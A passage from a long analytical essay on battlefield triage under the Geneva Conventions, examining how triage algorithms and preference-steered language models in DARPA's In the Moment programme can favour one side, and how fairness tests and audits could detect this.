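| Own soldier, critical | 3 hours | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Enemy soldier, critical | 2 hours | 80% | 50% | 0% |
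| Three own soldiers, lightly wounded | 1 hour each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lightly wounded will survive without immediate surgery, but only those who have it now can fight tomorrow. Each of three aims leads to a different use of surgical time.

| Aim | Who gets the three hours | Expected survivors among the two critical casualties | Soldiers returned to duty | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
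| Greatest urgency | Own critical soldier | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| Most lives saved | Enemy soldier, then one lightly wounded soldier | 0.8 | 1 | Probably |
| Most soldiers returned | The three lightly wounded soldiers | 0 | 3 | No |

The critical soldier on the team's own side is the most urgent case, because an hour's delay lowers his chance of survival by 60 percentage points and the enemy soldier's by 30. A team trying to save the most lives would treat the enemy soldier first, because his operation is shorter and more likely to work. Both approaches are based on the patients' wounds and the surgical time available, but only treating the most urgent case first clearly meets Article 12's test of urgency. Choosing patients to return the most soldiers to duty has no medical basis, and is unlawful whether or not the enemy soldier is there.

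A surgeon who preferred comrades would also start with the critical soldier on his own side, so the order alone does not show whether the decision was lawful. Swapping the uniforms would show it, because a surgeon who went by greatest urgency would still treat the casualty with the three-hour wound first if he were the enemy, while one who preferred comrades would not.

A force can avoid some of this conflict by treating lightly wounded soldiers separately. *War Wounds Treated by Primary Suture and Delayed Primary Suture*, a surgical text from the First World War, observed that lightly wounded men were worth more to the army than the severely wounded but tended to get less careful treatment when they shared a hospital. It proposed sending them by train to a separate place, where surgeons could close their wounds and keep the men until they healed. Similarly, if a nurse at a second table can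 clean the three light wounds while the surgeon operates on a critical casualty, the force can return three soldiers to duty without leaving that casualty to die. This works only if the second table does not take staff or supplies that the critical patients need. It would not have helped with penicillin, because there was no second supply.

### Deciding at the hospital door

According to Gross, the choice between saving a life and returning a soldier to duty was relatively rare in Iraq and Afghanistan. Questions about which local people to treat were more common. The coalition's medical rules of eligibility restricted admission mainly by who the patient was and the severity of the injury. Civilians caught in the crossfire could get emergency care to save "life, limb or eyesight", but hospitals sometimes turned other civilians away. Local soldiers who fought beside the coalition had to rely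 on a poorly functioning local system for further care, while severely injured Americans went on to better hospitals. Detainees were entitled to the same care as coalition soldiers and so did better than the coalition's allies. Children often received more care than the rules required, partly because refusing them would have brought bad publicity. Gross counts four or five classes of patient who received different care for identical injuries.

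The rules existed because a small hospital that fills up with long-stay patients cannot take the next casualty from any side, and because elaborate reconstructive surgery may do little for a patient whose local clinic cannot provide the follow-up. But the rules put medical staff in a hard position. *Clinical Partnering* presents a case in which a helicopter crew picks up policemen injured by roadside bombs. Policy directs such patients to a host-nation hospital, which lacks staff, equipment and money. The crew takes one of them to the international hospital anyway and tells a reporter on camera that the care there is better.

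The duty to care for the wounded and the ban on adverse distinction protect wounded people whether or not a hospital has admitted them. The rule on the order of treatment could be read narrowly as covering only admitted patients, but a force could then comply by admitting only its own soldiers. The customary ban on adverse distinction also covered the large part of the fighting in both countries that counted legally as civil war.

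An eligibility rule is therefore easiest to defend when it depends on what patients need and where else they can get it. If the local hospital can treat a broken arm, sending the patient there is not adverse treatment. But if it cannot treat a chest wound, and the coalition would never send its own soldier there with one, then sending a local patient there is a decision based on nationality. Similarly, a hospital may reasonably keep some beds free for the next critical casualties, but not reserve them for one nationality while a local patient dies outside.

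People with no medical reason for their choices can also decide who gets into a clinic. In *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, an interview study, one doctor recalled having 25 consultation coupons for several hundred people, while a Chadian nurse was telling the doctor to take local soldiers and 30 children were dying. Other respondents reported that local recruitment officers sold the coupons, so free care went only to people who could pay. Triage software in such a clinic could rank every admitted patient fairly, but only after someone else had chosen whom to admit.

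### Who may set the weight?

A surgeon who favours soldiers likely to return to duty may never say so, or may do it only once. A program needs a number. Suppose that it scores each use of the three surgical hours by adding the expected lives saved to *w* times the number of soldiers returned to duty, where *w* is the value of one returned soldier as a fraction of a life. The scores in the example are:

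- own critical soldier: 0.6
- enemy soldier and one lightly wounded soldier: 0.8 + *w*
- three lightly wounded soldiers: 3*w*

If *w* is zero, the program saves the most lives. Above 0.4, it leaves both critical casualties to die. Values in between have effects that the person choosing them might not expect. At 0.3, the program operates on the enemy (1.1 against 0.9). Without the enemy in the example, the program at the same setting treats the three soldiers with light wounds and leaves the team's own critical soldier to die (0.9 against 0.6). An officer who approved 0.3 as a modest allowance for military need would also have approved letting that soldier die.

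It is hard to find anyone suited to choose the number. The surgeon knows the patients but not the state of the battle, while the commander knows the battle but wants the soldiers back. The manufacturer knows neither, though a hurried unit may well use its default setting. Ministers can take political responsibility, but they might avoid it in the same way as whoever wrote the green-ink note, who asked for "military advantage" and left a general to decide what that meant. With software, somebody would have to define the term more precisely.

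The Cove's essay calls for clear ethical guidance, endorsed by command before a war begins, so that clinicians do not have to resolve these dilemmas case by case during the war. The timing is right, but neither a commander's nor a minister's endorsement can make a positive *w* lawful, because Article 12 has no exception for military necessity. A government that believes it needs one should argue openly for changing the treaty instead of putting the exception into a settings file.

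Even with *w* at zero, someone has to choose between ranking casualties by urgency and ranking them to save the most lives, and decide how much blood to hold back for casualties yet to arrive. These are medical decisions, but in the example the first determines which of two critically wounded men gets the operation. A senior medical officer is the natural person to make them, with a lawyer's advice, before anyone knows which side the next casualty will be on.

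## Can a triage algorithm be kept from favouring one side?

A triage program may still favour a defence ministry's own soldiers even if the ministry forbids any allowance for military need and deletes the field that records a casualty's side. Side correlates with many other facts about casualties, such as their clothing, where they fell and how much the force already knows about them. These facts can affect a ranking at four points: the goal the program maximises, its input data, the past cases it was trained on, and the rule that turns scores into an order.

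### Where side gets into a ranking

Some goals, such as returning soldiers to duty, favour one side almost by definition. Saving life-years can also favour one side if a program uses national life tables, because a 25-year-old from a poor country then has fewer years to gain than one from a rich country with the same wound. Even a goal of survival can do so, because survival depends on later care. Suppose a force flies its own wounded to a hospital at home and hands local civilians over to a clinic without a ventilator. More of the civilians will die after the same operation, so a program that predicts survival accurately will rate the operation as less worthwhile for them. Developers can avoid this by estimating what the next treatment would achieve if everyone got the same care afterwards.

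The inputs can contain proxies, which are facts that stand in for something the program has no record of. Uniforms and body armour are obvious proxies in a photograph. Others are accidental. *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications* describes a hypothetical system that learned from American data in which friendly troops were tall, and so tended to classify short people as combatants. A casualty who doesn't speak the medic's language will have less detailed notes. Having a blood type on file is also a proxy. Alnuaimi (2025), in *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform*, proposes a system, so far untested, that would store each soldier's age, known health conditions and blood type. A program that gave extra points to casualties whose blood it could match at once would favour those with stored profiles.

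Developers can't delete every proxy for a casualty's side without losing medical information. Body armour changes which wounds are likely, and location affects how long evacuation takes, whichever side the casualty is on.

Many programs learn from past cases, each labelled with the right answer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used health-care program whose developers used the cost of care to measure illness. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the program gave them lower risk scores than their illness warranted. Military developers could make a similar mistake. In one of the competitions described in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, teams wrote algorithms to predict which casualties would need life-saving interventions. That target is sensible, but if developers infer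 who needed an intervention from who received one, and medics were slower to treat prisoners, the program will learn that prisoners need fewer interventions.

Retraining can then reinforce the error. Alnuaimi's design would periodically retrain the model on data from the field. A prisoner ranked low there gets fewer interventions, so the prisoner's record becomes another example of someone who needed few. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, describe the same kind of feedback loop in software that helps choose targets.

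The rule that converts scores into ranks is the easiest part to overlook. In Alnuaimi's design, a medic can load a new file of thresholds without touching the trained model, so one edited file could reorder the queue. Researchers have also made systems partial on purpose, as with the "low fairness" setting in *DecisionFlow* (2025). Thresholds can also differ between people. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* (Krygier, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a Polish system that stores personal normal ranges for each soldier. Its standard pulse range is 50 to 110 beats a minute. Suppose a very fit soldier has a personal upper limit of 95, and he and a stranger both have a pulse of 105, with everything else normal. The program would mark the soldier yellow and, using the standard range, the stranger green. Using personal ranges is medically sound, but a force has them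 only for its own people.

### A casualty with no sensor

The Polish system also illustrates what may be the most serious proxy, a sensor that only one side wears. Soldiers wear a forehead band and a chest strap that measure breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The readings go by radio every minute to a server intended for brigade headquarters, and the program marks each soldier on a map as green, yellow, red or blue. Red raises an alert that a medical operator must handle. Blue means no pulse and a survival chance of zero. Within a colour, the estimated chance of survival may decide who is evacuated first.

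If any of the four readings is missing, the program does not calculate a new colour. A prisoner or civilian without the equipment does not appear on the map. A bad signal can also show a soldier as blue, the colour for no pulse, which is one reason Krygier and colleagues insist that a first responder confirm any survival chance of zero.

Healthy wearers can also set off alerts. Krygier and colleagues tested the system with simulated signals and on 30 unwounded volunteer soldiers. One volunteer was flagged red with a pulse of 161 after the testers made him run with a heavy load. Others had critically low oxygen readings because the testers had deliberately attached a sensor loosely. An evacuation team that relied only on the alerts could set out for a tired soldier, unaware of a bleeding prisoner beside him whom the system had not flagged.

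Other programs might fill the gap with a default score. Suppose a program scores casualties from 0 to 100 by how much an hour's delay would harm them. One soldier has a bullet wound in the abdomen and scores 40, another has a broken arm and scores 12, and a third has a cut hand and scores 5. A prisoner has the same abdominal wound as the first soldier and would also score 40 if he had a sensor.

| What the program does | Prisoner's score | Prisoner's place |
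|---|---|---|
| Treats no reading as no problem | 0 | Last, behind the cut hand |
| Enters the average of past casualties | 10 | Third, behind the broken arm |
| Assumes the worst | 100 | First, ahead of the identical wound |
| Shows "not measured" and asks for a check | None, then 40 | Level with the identical wound |

None of the default numbers is right, because each treats a missing measurement as a finding about the patient. Assuming the worst is safer for the prisoner, but it would also send every lightly hurt civilian to the front of the queue. More elaborate ways of guessing the missing values do not remove the problem. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reports research in which such guesses tended to become more unfair as the share of missing data grew, and unequal group sizes contributed to the unfairness. Both conditions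 would be present if a few prisoners without sensors were triaged among many soldiers who had them.

Checking a prisoner takes a medic time, though less if the unit carries spare sensors. If nobody can reach him, the display should show him as unranked instead of placing him at the bottom of the list.

Cameras and radar on drones or ground robots could narrow the gap, since they can examine people who wear no special equipment. Violante reported in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (December 2026) that a University of Maryland team had won the final of DARPA's contest, and $1.5 million, with drones and four-legged robots. But remote sensing brings back the visual proxies. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, who are developing the British drone ATRACT, warn in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (2026) that uneven data on ethnic groups,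 uniforms or types of injury could influence whom the system finds and prioritises. They have collected images of people with a wide range of skin tones and ages, but have not yet tested the drone.

### Three tests of impartiality

The simplest test is blinding, which checks whether the program works without side among its inputs. A swap test goes further. The tester runs the same case twice, changing only the marker for side, and checks that the rank stays the same. A third test compares the share of urgent casualties on each side whom the program failed to mark as urgent.

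A program can pass the first two and fail the third badly. Suppose 100 of a force's own soldiers and 100 outsiders (prisoners and civilians) all need urgent treatment. The program flags nine out of ten of those who have a sensor but nobody without one, because the default score is too low.

| | Own soldiers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent casualties | 100 | 100 |
| With a working sensor | 90 | 10 |
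| Flagged as urgent | 81 | 9 |
| Missed | 19 | 91 |

The program has no field for a casualty's side, so it passes the blinding test. It also passes the swap test, because switching a marker it doesn't use can't affect its output. Yet it misses 91% of the urgent outsiders and 19% of the urgent soldiers.

A stricter swap would catch this. The tester would keep the wound and the body the same but change everything that depends on which side the person is on, including the sensor, the medical file, the language and the clothes. This is closer to counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision be the same if the person had belonged to the other group.

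Blinding is still worth doing. The best evidence comes from civilian medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models on thousands of cases based on records from a Boston emergency department, running each case twice with the patient's gender and first name swapped. The urgency level differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing name, age and gender cut the rate for one model, Gemini-3-Flash, from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as the 0.4% found when a case was repeated unchanged. Any swap test needs to include such repeats, so that testers don't mistake random variation for bias.

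Telling a model to ignore a fact works less well than withholding it. Aljohani and colleagues told ten open models to disregard race, language, insurance and similar details in children's emergency cases, then added one such detail at a time. One general-purpose model still changed its answer 16% of the time. A version they trained further on triage cases did so 5% of the time. Larger models and medical ones were not reliably better. The researchers also counted shifts towards less urgent and more urgent levels separately, which matters in battlefield triage because a prisoner whom the program wrongly ranks too low may die as a result.

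Comparing missed cases can also fail to reveal bias, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In Young and Matthews' study, the model with the highest rate of changes, 43.8%, rated women as less urgent about as often as it did men. A triage program could similarly under-rank enemies with chest wounds and over-rank enemies with leg wounds, yet show no overall difference between the sides. Article 12 protects each wounded person, so over-ranking some enemies would not make up for under-ranking others.

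Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, can't replace these tests either. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had nearly equal calibration for men and women but was about twice as likely to downgrade the female version of a case as the male one. Young and Matthews cite a mathematical proof that, except in degenerate cases, several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. Soldiers in body armour and civilians without it will usually differ in this way. For a rule about the order of care, the strict swap and the comparison of missed urgent cases seem the two tests to require, because the swap protects the individual and the comparison finds failures that nobody thought to simulate.

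### Could software be fairer than a grieving medic?

Some evidence suggests that an algorithm would not need to be very impartial to match people. In the interviews for *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, every doctor who raised the choice between a French casualty and an enemy expected to treat the French one first, even if he was less badly hurt. None had faced that choice. One said the soldiers present would have reacted badly to the alternative. Another described "informal discrimination" in evacuation, where the troops who picked up the wounded put French soldiers ahead of prisoners and foreign allies. Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, found similar leanings among civilians, with 2,296 laypeople openly favouring their own groups when they judged hypothetical pandemic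 triage cases.

A triage program has not lost a friend in the fighting and has no comrades watching its decisions. Testers can also give it the same wound ten thousand times, changing only the casualty's side, which they could not do with a surgeon. If they find a fault, one update can correct it in every unit. This is a strong argument, and it requires only that the software be less biased than the people it advises.

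Not all carers are partial, though. Hadida, Wacht and colleagues surveyed 281 Israeli health workers in 2021 for *Attitudes of nurses, paramedics, and medics towards security prisoners* (2024). They found no link between the workers' nationality and their attitudes to people imprisoned for security offences. Workers who had treated such prisoners had more positive attitudes. The survey is weak evidence that care was equal, because it included only 33 Arab staff and measured attitudes rather than treatment. Hadida and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which some nurses thought a patient's acts of terrorism were a reason to refuse or postpone care.

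The more serious reply is that an algorithm's bias could affect more patients than a medic's and be harder to see. A medic who favours comrades harms the patients within reach, and other medics may behave differently. The Polish developers want their system to handle up to 1,000 soldiers at once, and a flaw in it would push every ranking the same way. The bias would not look like favouritism, because the prisoner would just have a low number. Writing about targeting, Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* that speed and opacity leave users less time to notice such errors. Bode and Bhila point to research suggesting that people can keep repeating a bias they picked up from an AI system after they stop using it, which would weaken the medic as a safeguard.

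Software is probably more impartial than people when it compares patients for whom it has equally good data. But much of the unfairness the French doctors described happened earlier, when soldiers decided whom to pick up. A program that relies on wearables would have no data on the people the soldiers left behind, so its records would make that choice look neutral without changing it.

### What an audit would have to record

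An auditor needs to reconstruct what the program had to go on, what it recommended and what people then did. For each casualty, the log should hold:

- every reading, with its quality, and every gap, with the reason for it and any default that filled it
- the version of the model and of the threshold file
- the score, the rank and any change that a person made
- the times of discovery, first assessment, treatment and evacuation
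- the outcome, and a later medical judgment of how urgent the case had been

Times matter because casualties who are ranked fairly can still receive unequal care. In *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026) used a civilian emergency department's event log to audit its decisions, delays, repeated steps and departures from the usual procedure. A battlefield log must also include people whom responders found but never entered into the system, or the figures will omit the casualties who were treated worst.

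The log must also record each casualty's side, since nobody can compare the groups without it. The ranking program should have no access to that field, and the force should restrict who else can see it, because a list of wounded enemies is also useful to intelligence officers. Auditors will need the thresholds as well. Krygier and colleagues have kept their system's critical values confidential as intellectual property. That is understandable for a company, but it would prevent an outside auditor from checking why one casualty was rated red and another yellow.

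Some casualties will arrive unconscious, in civilian clothes and without papers, and nobody may ever learn which side they were on. Leaving them out of a check for bias is risky. In a civilian audit of insurance decisions, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports that excluding records with unknown details left wider margins of error for race and ethnicity. Excluding the unknowns could also hide strong favouritism in either direction. Suppose a program missed 8 of 40 urgent soldiers and 4 of 20 urgent enemies, which is 20% of each group, and also 10 of 20 urgent people whose side is unknown. If those ten were all enemies and the other ten unknowns were soldiers, the program missed 16% of urgent soldiers and 47% of urgent enemies. If it was the other way round, it missed 36% of the soldiers and 13% of the enemies.

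More statistics can't settle that, but an auditor can run swap tests on invented cases, where the auditor decides which side each casualty is on. The auditor can also compare casualties who had a sensor with those who did not, since the log can record this even for a casualty whose name is unknown.

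## Should a triage system copy the preferences of the medic who uses it?

Most of the biases described so far enter a triage program by accident. Through In the Moment, DARPA funds researchers to build software that deliberately takes on a particular person's preferences, on the theory that medics will more readily hand decisions to software that chooses as they would. But the researchers have measured and copied some preferences that the Geneva Conventions forbid medics to act on.

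### What DARPA asked for

Engineers usually test software against known right answers, but experienced medics often disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), therefore proposed to base trust in the software on whether it shares the attributes of people whom the force already trusts. DARPA wanted software that could work "human-off-the-loop", with nobody approving each decision, and it excluded proposals that needed a human to make the difficult decisions. DARPA told contestants in its Triage Challenge, in which robots search for casualties, that In the Moment is a separate program.

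DARPA gave two examples of long-term uses but did not ask anyone to build either system. In the first, soldiers with little medical training might rely on a program modelled on a group of carefully chosen experts, and the whole force would use the same model. In the second, the commander of a combat hospital might tune a program to his or her own way of deciding and then let it triage alone. DARPA noted that this commander would probably bear responsibility for the program's decisions.

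An experiment in the programme has four steps:

1. A medic answers questions about imaginary casualties, each forcing a choice on which experts disagree.
2. Researchers turn the answers into a score for each attribute, for instance from 0 to 1.
3. They set an AI decision-maker, often one built on a language model, to the same scores, and set others differently.
4. The medic reads the choices of several unnamed decision-makers, rates how far each deserves trust, and picks one to delegate to.

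The evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four attributes:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their closeness to the medic's own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
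- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) chose differently in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*. They concentrated on two attributes, the wish to save as many lives as possible and the wish to save people who will function well afterwards, such as by being able to return to duty. In an early study with ten participants, they also scored how much each person prioritised the success of the mission. Considering return to duty and mission success brings back the reasoning behind reverse triage.

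### How researchers steer the software

The early method was to tell a language model in words what to value. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists to test six attributes. Each possible answer shows a high or a low level of an attribute. The attributes include fairness, which the team defined as valuing nobody more for their group, identity or past actions, and moral desert, which means favouring patients with more moral merit.

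The team steered a model by describing the attribute and the desired level in the model's instructions. They also asked each question five times with that instruction and five times with the opposite one, and counted each answer given under the opposite instruction as a vote against that answer. Without steering, the best model matched the target about half the time. With steering and voting, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. These figures measure how often the model followed its target, which is different from how well it triaged. When the target was low fairness, a model could score as correct by favouring a friend or someone of high status.

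*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows a steered and an unsteered model side by side. In its example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The unsteered model chooses to treat the thief first because of those injuries. With the moral desert setting on high, the same model chooses the other person first because that patient has more "moral merit", according to its explanation. A user can change the setting by editing a single value.

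A newer method, few-shot comparative regression, uses a formula instead of the language model to make the final choice. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, give the model a definition of each attribute and five worked examples similar to the case. The model writes out its reasoning, then scores every option for how strongly it shows each attribute. The formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's own. If option *a* scores *s₁, s₂, …* and the person's scores are *t₁, t₂, …*, the distance is √[(*s₁* − *t₁*)² + (*s₂* − *t₂*)² + …]. Adams and colleagues tested the method on general moral questions and chatbot replies. Kitware, which developed the method, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that it also used it for simulated military triage.

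To illustrate how the formula handles a medic's partiality, suppose the program scores two options on how well they follow medical urgency and on affiliation focus. Two medics each score 0.9 for urgency, but one scores 0.6 for affiliation focus and the other 0.7.

| Option | Urgency | Affiliation | Distance from the medic at 0.6 | Distance from the medic at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the badly wounded stranger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
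| Treat the less badly wounded comrade | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The program treats the stranger first for one medic and the comrade first for the other, even though both medics' urgency scores match the stranger's option exactly. Affiliation can outweigh urgency because the formula adds up the gaps and treats none of them as a limit.

### Do medics trust a program that decides as they do?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, and analysed data from 64 of the 75. Each participant judged three AIs: one set close to the participant's own scores, one set far from them, and an unsteered baseline. Trust rose only slightly as the match got closer, with a correlation of 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. When participants had to pick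 between the closely matched AI and the baseline, they picked the matched one 85% of the time.

Squaring the correlation of 0.22 gives 0.048, so matching accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest presumably reflects factors such as how trusting each participant is in general. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two ratings picked at random, the one with the closer match will show higher trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

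The 85% is compatible with such a weak correlation because a participant who trusts two systems almost equally must still pick one, so a slight but steady preference can produce a large majority. The figure meets DARPA's target for the programme's second phase. It doesn't measure how many medics would delegate at all, because the forced choice didn't let participants keep the decision themselves.

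Cohn and colleagues got weaker results. In a trial with 32 participants, including military medics, doctors and nurses, they found no significant link between matching and trust. A later study found a link for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, quality of life. The team then devised a new way to score the attributes, reanalysed the later study and found a link for both. Because the quality-of-life link appeared only after the scoring changed, the result needs repeating with new participants.

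The attributes may be real habits. McVay and colleagues report, though without effect sizes, that participants' scores predicted their behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and their decisions about evacuation.

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the procedure but gives no results. Researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure how much each participant focused on merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life that a patient could expect. Participants then reviewed the responses of a lead medic, who was either aligned with them or not, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic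 was an AI.

Hiding the AI, as Cohn and colleagues also did, keeps participants' feelings about machines out of their judgments. But it means the trials measure whether medics would delegate to a like-minded colleague. A medic who knows the adviser is software may trust it less, or may follow it even when it is wrong.

None of these studies shows that patients would do better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh its accuracy as well as its values. A program could match a medic's priorities exactly and still miss internal bleeding.

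### When experts disagree about something the law has settled

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) opens with the usual defence of this research, that triage of critical casualties often has no single right answer and experts will disagree. If so, a program's priorities have to come from somebody. Viktoria Greanya, chief scientist at the company Parallax, says in Drexel News' *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* that the AI should be able to align with the specific person who is delegating.

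The defence has some merit. A hospital commander who answers for a program's decisions has good reason to want them to resemble her own. Giving every unit the same manufacturer's priorities would not make those priorities neutral. DARPA also objected to adopting the self-driving car makers' practice of fixing values in advance, because military guidance changes from one situation to the next.

But when experts disagree, some of their answers may still be unlawful. The Conventions let surgeons decide whether to risk a long operation, but not whether an attacker deserves to wait for treatment. The last column below applies Article 12 and the Protocols to the programme's attributes, and is not the researchers' assessment.

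| Attribute | Effect of a high setting | May it affect who gets care first? |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus or moral desert | People to blame for the situation wait | No |
| Affiliation focus | The medic's own unit goes first | No |
| Mission success | Patients whose treatment helps the mission go first | No |
| Quality of life | Patients likely to function well afterwards go first | Doubtful, and no if it means fitness for duty |
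| Number of lives saved | Patients who are easier to save go first | Probably |
| Search or stay | The medic leaves patients to look for others | Yes |
| Personal safety | The medic takes fewer risks | Yes, if the limit is the same for every patient |

Like reverse triage, affiliation focus breaks the rule even when no enemy is present.

Trust is a misleading measure of success for the attributes marked "no". A medic who is strongly loyal to the unit would presumably trust a program more if it favoured the unit too. The program would then score better the more closely its unlawful favouritism matched the medic's.

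Copying a preference also makes it firmer than it was in the person. The French military doctors in the Sahel who expected to put their own side first had never faced that choice, and some might have acted differently with a French casualty and an enemy in front of them. A program tuned to their answers would apply the preference every time. A model based on several experts could spread it further. DARPA expected its evaluations to use a pool of perhaps three to five trusted people. If a force built its shared model from so few, and most of them favoured their own side, every unit would get their bias.

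In *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, Lewis and Wiheba (2026) start from the premise that the law of war places duties on people, not machines. A person who relies on AI must know the duty, intend in good faith to carry it out, and be able to evaluate and challenge the AI's output. Their worked examples concern relief for civilians, but the test fits triage too. A medic has little reason to challenge a program that copies his partiality, because its choices look right to him.

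### Near-ties and research probes

Blame and affiliation are not permitted grounds for choosing between patients, even when their injuries are about equal. So it is not enough to reply that merit and affiliation would only break ties, which is how Dstl describes its affiliation question ("with all injuries being comparable"). The methods also don't limit steering to ties. In ALIGN, the thief was the more badly hurt of the two patients, and in the invented case above, the stranger was clearly the more urgent.

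A more persuasive argument is that the attributes are research probes. To find out whether matching affects trust, researchers need questions on which medics differ, and loyalty to comrades is one of them. Measuring a preference does not breach the Conventions. DARPA also planned for a separate team to advise on law, ethics and policy and to draft a certification model for triage algorithms.

This is a good defence of the experiments, but it does not cover the uses that may follow. According to Kitware, the second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber security and aims at human-off-the-loop delegation. McVay and colleagues list an emergency back-up and a "force multiplier" among the possible uses in military medicine. DARPA hoped that service members could someday use such questions in the field to tune a program before accepting it. ALIGN is open source, so a company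 could build a product on it, and the moral-desert setting would remain unless the company deliberately removed it.

A force could also lawfully use the measurements without steering, by showing medics their own scores during training. A medic with a strong affiliation focus would then learn of it before having to triage a prisoner.

### Personal settings within lawful limits

A sounder design would rank patients on medical grounds alone. Medics could set their own preferences only for choices that the law leaves open, such as how long to search for more casualties or how much danger to accept.

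Developers should leave merit, affiliation and mission out of the program, because setting them to zero to remove favouritism could make it discriminate against the force's own soldiers. In the distance formula, a target of zero counts against any option with a high affiliation score. Suppose that a comrade now has the worse wound, and treating him scores 0.9 for both urgency and affiliation. Treating a less badly wounded stranger scores 0.4 for urgency and 0.1 for affiliation. For a medic whose targets are 0.9 for urgency and zero for affiliation, the distance is 0.90 for the comrade and 0.51 for the stranger. The program picks the smaller distance, so it ranks the stranger first.

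*DecisionFlow* offers part of what such a design needs. Its program lists the facts that bear on each option, gives each a weight and drops those below a cut-off before choosing. In one example, when a user asks for fairness, the program bases its decision on injury severity and leaves out social identity and age. A lawful product would have to exclude social identity whatever the user asked for, but keep age where it affects the medical risk. It would also need a more dependable filter, since a language model sets the weights and human reviewers identified the filtering as a key area for improvement. Withholding a fact has worked better than telling a model to ignore it, so developers would do better to remove information about side and blame before the case reaches the model.

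Even lawful settings can favour one side. If a unit reaches its own wounded first, a medic who prefers to stay with current patients will mostly be staying with comrades. A medic who puts personal safety first may leave more enemy wounded untreated, because those casualties lie closer to the enemy's guns. Testers would therefore need to repeat the strict swap test, which changes everything that depends on a casualty's side, at every permitted setting. Six attributes with seven levels each, as in one of Adams and colleagues' benchmarks, give 117,649 combinations. Their method makes this manageable because the model scores each case once and only the arithmetic changes with the setting. With written instructions, testers would have to run the model again for every combination.

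A medic would also need to know how faithfully the program follows a setting. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three then-leading models on simulated pairs of patients and found that they varied significantly in how well they adopted one clinician's preferences. In *DecisionFlow*'s tests on an enlarged set of 200 triage cases, GPT-4o gave the intended answer 90.5% of the time for high settings and 68% for low ones. Newer models may do better, but a force would have to test its own product to find out.

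If a system copies its medic's preferences, even within lawful limits, two soldiers with the same wound could get different care depending on who is on duty. Human medics already differ in this way, but a force that tuned its software to each of them would be preserving the difference on purpose. This is another reason to let a senior medical officer choose between treating the most urgent patient and saving the most lives. Personal settings make more sense where the medic bears the risk or knows the ground, such as when deciding whether to cross an open field to look for another casualty.

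## Do trauma prediction models work for enemies, civilians and children?

Even if a triage program ignores blame, loyalty and military need, its medical estimates may be accurate for the soldiers whose records trained it and wrong for other people. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a score designed for children performed poorly on wounded children. Few studies have tested prediction models on local adults, and nobody seems to have published a test on enemy fighters alone.

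### Who is in the registry

American military models are trained mainly on the Department of Defense Trauma Registry, which the US military's Joint Trauma System calls its flagship product on its *Registries* page. The registry holds the injuries, treatment and outcomes of patients of any nationality whom American surgical teams and hospitals admitted in the war zone. Schauer's *An analysis of casualties presenting to military emergency departments* counted 28,222 adults who had emergency-department procedures between January 2007 and August 2016.

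| Group | Adults | Share of all adults | Explosive injuries | Gunshot wounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 11,665 | 41.3% | 62.3% | 15.5% |
| Coalition forces | 2,259 | 8.0% | 66.7% | 19.2% |
| Host-nation forces | 6,795 | 24.1% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
| "Humanitarian" patients | 5,760 | 20.4% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Contractors | 1,616 | 5.7% | 43.8% | 9.5% |
| Other | 127 | 0.5% | 49.6% | 20.5% |

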